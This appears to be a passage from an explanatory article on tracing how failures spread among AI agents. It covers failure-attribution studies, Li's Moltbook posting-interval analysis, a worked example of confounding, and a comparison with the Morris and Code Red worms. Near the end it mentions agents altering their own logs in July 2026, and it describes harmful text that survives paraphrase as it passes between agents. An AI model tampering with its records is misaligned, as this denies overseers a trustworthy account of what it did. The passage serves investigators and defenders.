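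Automatic tracing is much less reliable when several agents have worked on one task and nobody planted anything. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) proposed having a language model read the log of such a task and name the agent and step responsible. The model read the log all at once, step by step, or by repeatedly choosing the half that contained the mistake. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared these and newer methods on 220 failures. The best method that used only the logs named the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Rerunning the system to check the candidates raised step accuracy to 33.3%. If each step is traced correctly about 30% of the time and errors are independent, a trace through three agents would be entirely correct in about 3% of cases, so people have to check each link themselves.

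Researchers also define the step to look for in different ways. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines it as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. Chen and colleagues instead choose the point where the failure became inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent misses it, they assign the failure to the fact-checking agent. Their definition helps an operator decide what to repair, but an investigator looking for the source of an outbreak needs to find the agent that invented the fact.

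Tracing a failure across AI agents back to its earliest case may lead to a person. Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and drew worldwide attention when its agents seemed to found a religion and declare hostility toward humanity. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, traced six such topics to the first accounts to post about them. Many agents on the platform wake on a schedule, at intervals of four hours or more, so Li expected regular posting from agents acting on their own and irregular posting when people prompted them. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap, taking values below 0.5 as a sign of an autonomous agent and values above 1 as a sign of human influence. None of the six topics clearly began with an autonomous agent, and in four the evidence pointed to people.

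An agent that wakes every four hours and decides at random whether to post, with the same odds each time, has a value below 1 on this measure, however rarely it posts. A higher value needs another explanation, but that can be a single interruption. Moltbook was offline for 44 hours during the study, and an account with 20 gaps of four hours and one of 44 hours has a value of about 1.4. Investigators should leave out gaps caused by outages. The account that posted first may also not be the author's, because a security hole in Moltbook let people post as any agent.

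### A worked example

In this invented example, an operator runs 10,000 agents, and 400 of them fail in the same way. Some of the agents read a shared message board.

| | Agents | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the board | 2,000 | 300 | 15% |
| Did not read it | 8,000 | 100 | 1.25% |
| All | 10,000 | 400 | 4% |

If the 2,000 readers had failed at the same 1.25% rate as the other agents, 25 would have failed. Instead, 300 did, an excess of 275, or 69% of all 400 failures. An operator might conclude that the agents were infecting one another through the board.

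The message records contradict this. Only 60 of the 300 readers that failed had first seen a post by an agent that had already failed. The other 240 had seen only a post by an outsider, so the board was mainly a shared source. Agent-to-agent spread through the board can explain at most 60 failures, or 15% of all failures. At least 215 of the 275 excess failures must have another cause, most likely the outsider's post.

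The true number could be anywhere from 0 to 60. To narrow that range, the operator needs to know how many readers saw a failed agent's post without failing. Suppose that all 2,000 readers saw the outsider's post and 400 of them also saw one from a failed agent. The failure rate is then 15% both in this group (60 of 400) and among the rest (240 of 1,600), so the agents' posts seem to have added nothing. If only 100 readers saw a failed agent's post, 60% of them failed, compared with 12.6% of the rest. About 13 of the 100 would have failed anyway, so the agents' posts explain about 47 failures.

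Deleting the outsider's post early could have prevented more than the 240 failures. If the agents that misled the other 60 had picked up the behaviour from that post, most of those 60 would not have failed either.

### When the calculation misleads

The readers may have had different tasks from the other agents. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 agents have an impossible task, that a fifth of these fail whether or not they read the board, and that no other agent fails. Stuck agents tend to look for help, so suppose also that 1,500 of the 2,000 read the board. There would then be 300 failures among readers and 100 among non-readers, as in the table, although the board caused none of them. The operator should compare readers and non-readers with the same task.

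*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) shows that the problem is general. If people with similar traits tend to form ties, researchers who see connected people behaving alike cannot tell whether they influenced one another without making strong assumptions or measuring the right traits. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) adds that connected people often share surroundings that affect them all. For agents, these surroundings include the model version, the prompt and the installed tools.

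An agent might also open the board only after it has done something wrong, to find out how others dealt with the same problem. If 200 of the 300 failed readers did this, the operator should count them as non-readers. That leaves 100 failures among 1,800 readers and 300 among 8,200 non-readers, and the excess falls from 275 to about 34.

The limit of 60 also depends on complete records of contact. Agents may have exchanged the text through shared files or outside websites. An agent can pass on harmful text without failing itself, so the operator has to count such agents as sources too.

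### Where the comparison with networks breaks down

**Identical output can come from identical models.** When investigators found the Morris worm's code on unconnected machines, they knew that the same program had reached each of them. But two agents that run the same model may write the same unusual sentence without having received anything in common. The constant seed in the first Code Red made infected machines probe the same addresses independently, although all of those machines had received the worm. To check whether a marker can arise without spreading, the operator can give the same task to several hundred fresh agents that have not seen the suspect item. If none of 300 produces the marker, agents probably produce it on their own less than 1% of the time.

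**Agents change the wording of text as they pass it on.** Security tools can follow data from an untrusted source through an ordinary program. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains that this does not transfer directly to agents, because they paraphrase, summarise or translate what they read. Zha and Wang wrote a program that searches for harmful text whose effect survives summarising. Searching by meaning finds more cases than searching for exact copies, but it also picks up agents that reached the same idea on their own.

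**An agent's failure is a matter of degree.** A server either runs a worm or does not, but an agent may hint at a forbidden action, attempt it badly or carry it out in full. In the study by Chen and colleagues, experts working independently disagreed fairly often about which agent and which step had caused a failure. Their agreement scores were 0.72 and 0.64, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

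The definition of failure can change the result. Suppose a looser definition adds failures equal to 2% of each group in the worked example, or 40 readers and 160 others. The excess among readers is still 275, but total failures rise from 400 to 600, so the share of failures attributed to the board drops from 69% to 46%. The operator should choose the definition before counting, and the people who apply it should not know which agents had read the board.

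### What is easier with agents

Code Red's investigators had to infer when each machine was infected from its first probe to reach their network telescope. An operator of AI agents may have a timestamped log of every message its agents sent and opened, and can build much of the infection tree directly from that log.

Such logs need to include what the agents read. In tests by Chen and colleagues, one method found the decisive step in 30% of cases with full logs but in only 17% when the logs left out the agents' inputs and the description of the system. They also examined 184 failures in an older collection that recorded only outputs, and judged that developers could not reliably identify the cause of at least 21%. AgentTracer needs the user's request, the agent's written reasoning, and each tool call with its result. It assumes that an attacker cannot change these records. Agents may be able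 to change them, as some did on a small scale in July 2026, so the operator should store copies where agents cannot write.

Investigators are also less likely to have complete logs when the agents belong to several companies. Each company would have only its own part of the tree, and investigators would face the same reluctance to share records that limits the tracing of worms between networks.

An operator can also run an experiment that was never possible on the public internet. It can start a few hundred isolated copies, let a random half read the saved contents of the board, and give both halves the same mix of tasks. Because access is random, stuck agents seeking out the board can't bias the comparison. To separate spread between agents from the effect of the outsider's post, the operator needs a third group that sees the board with only the agents' posts removed.
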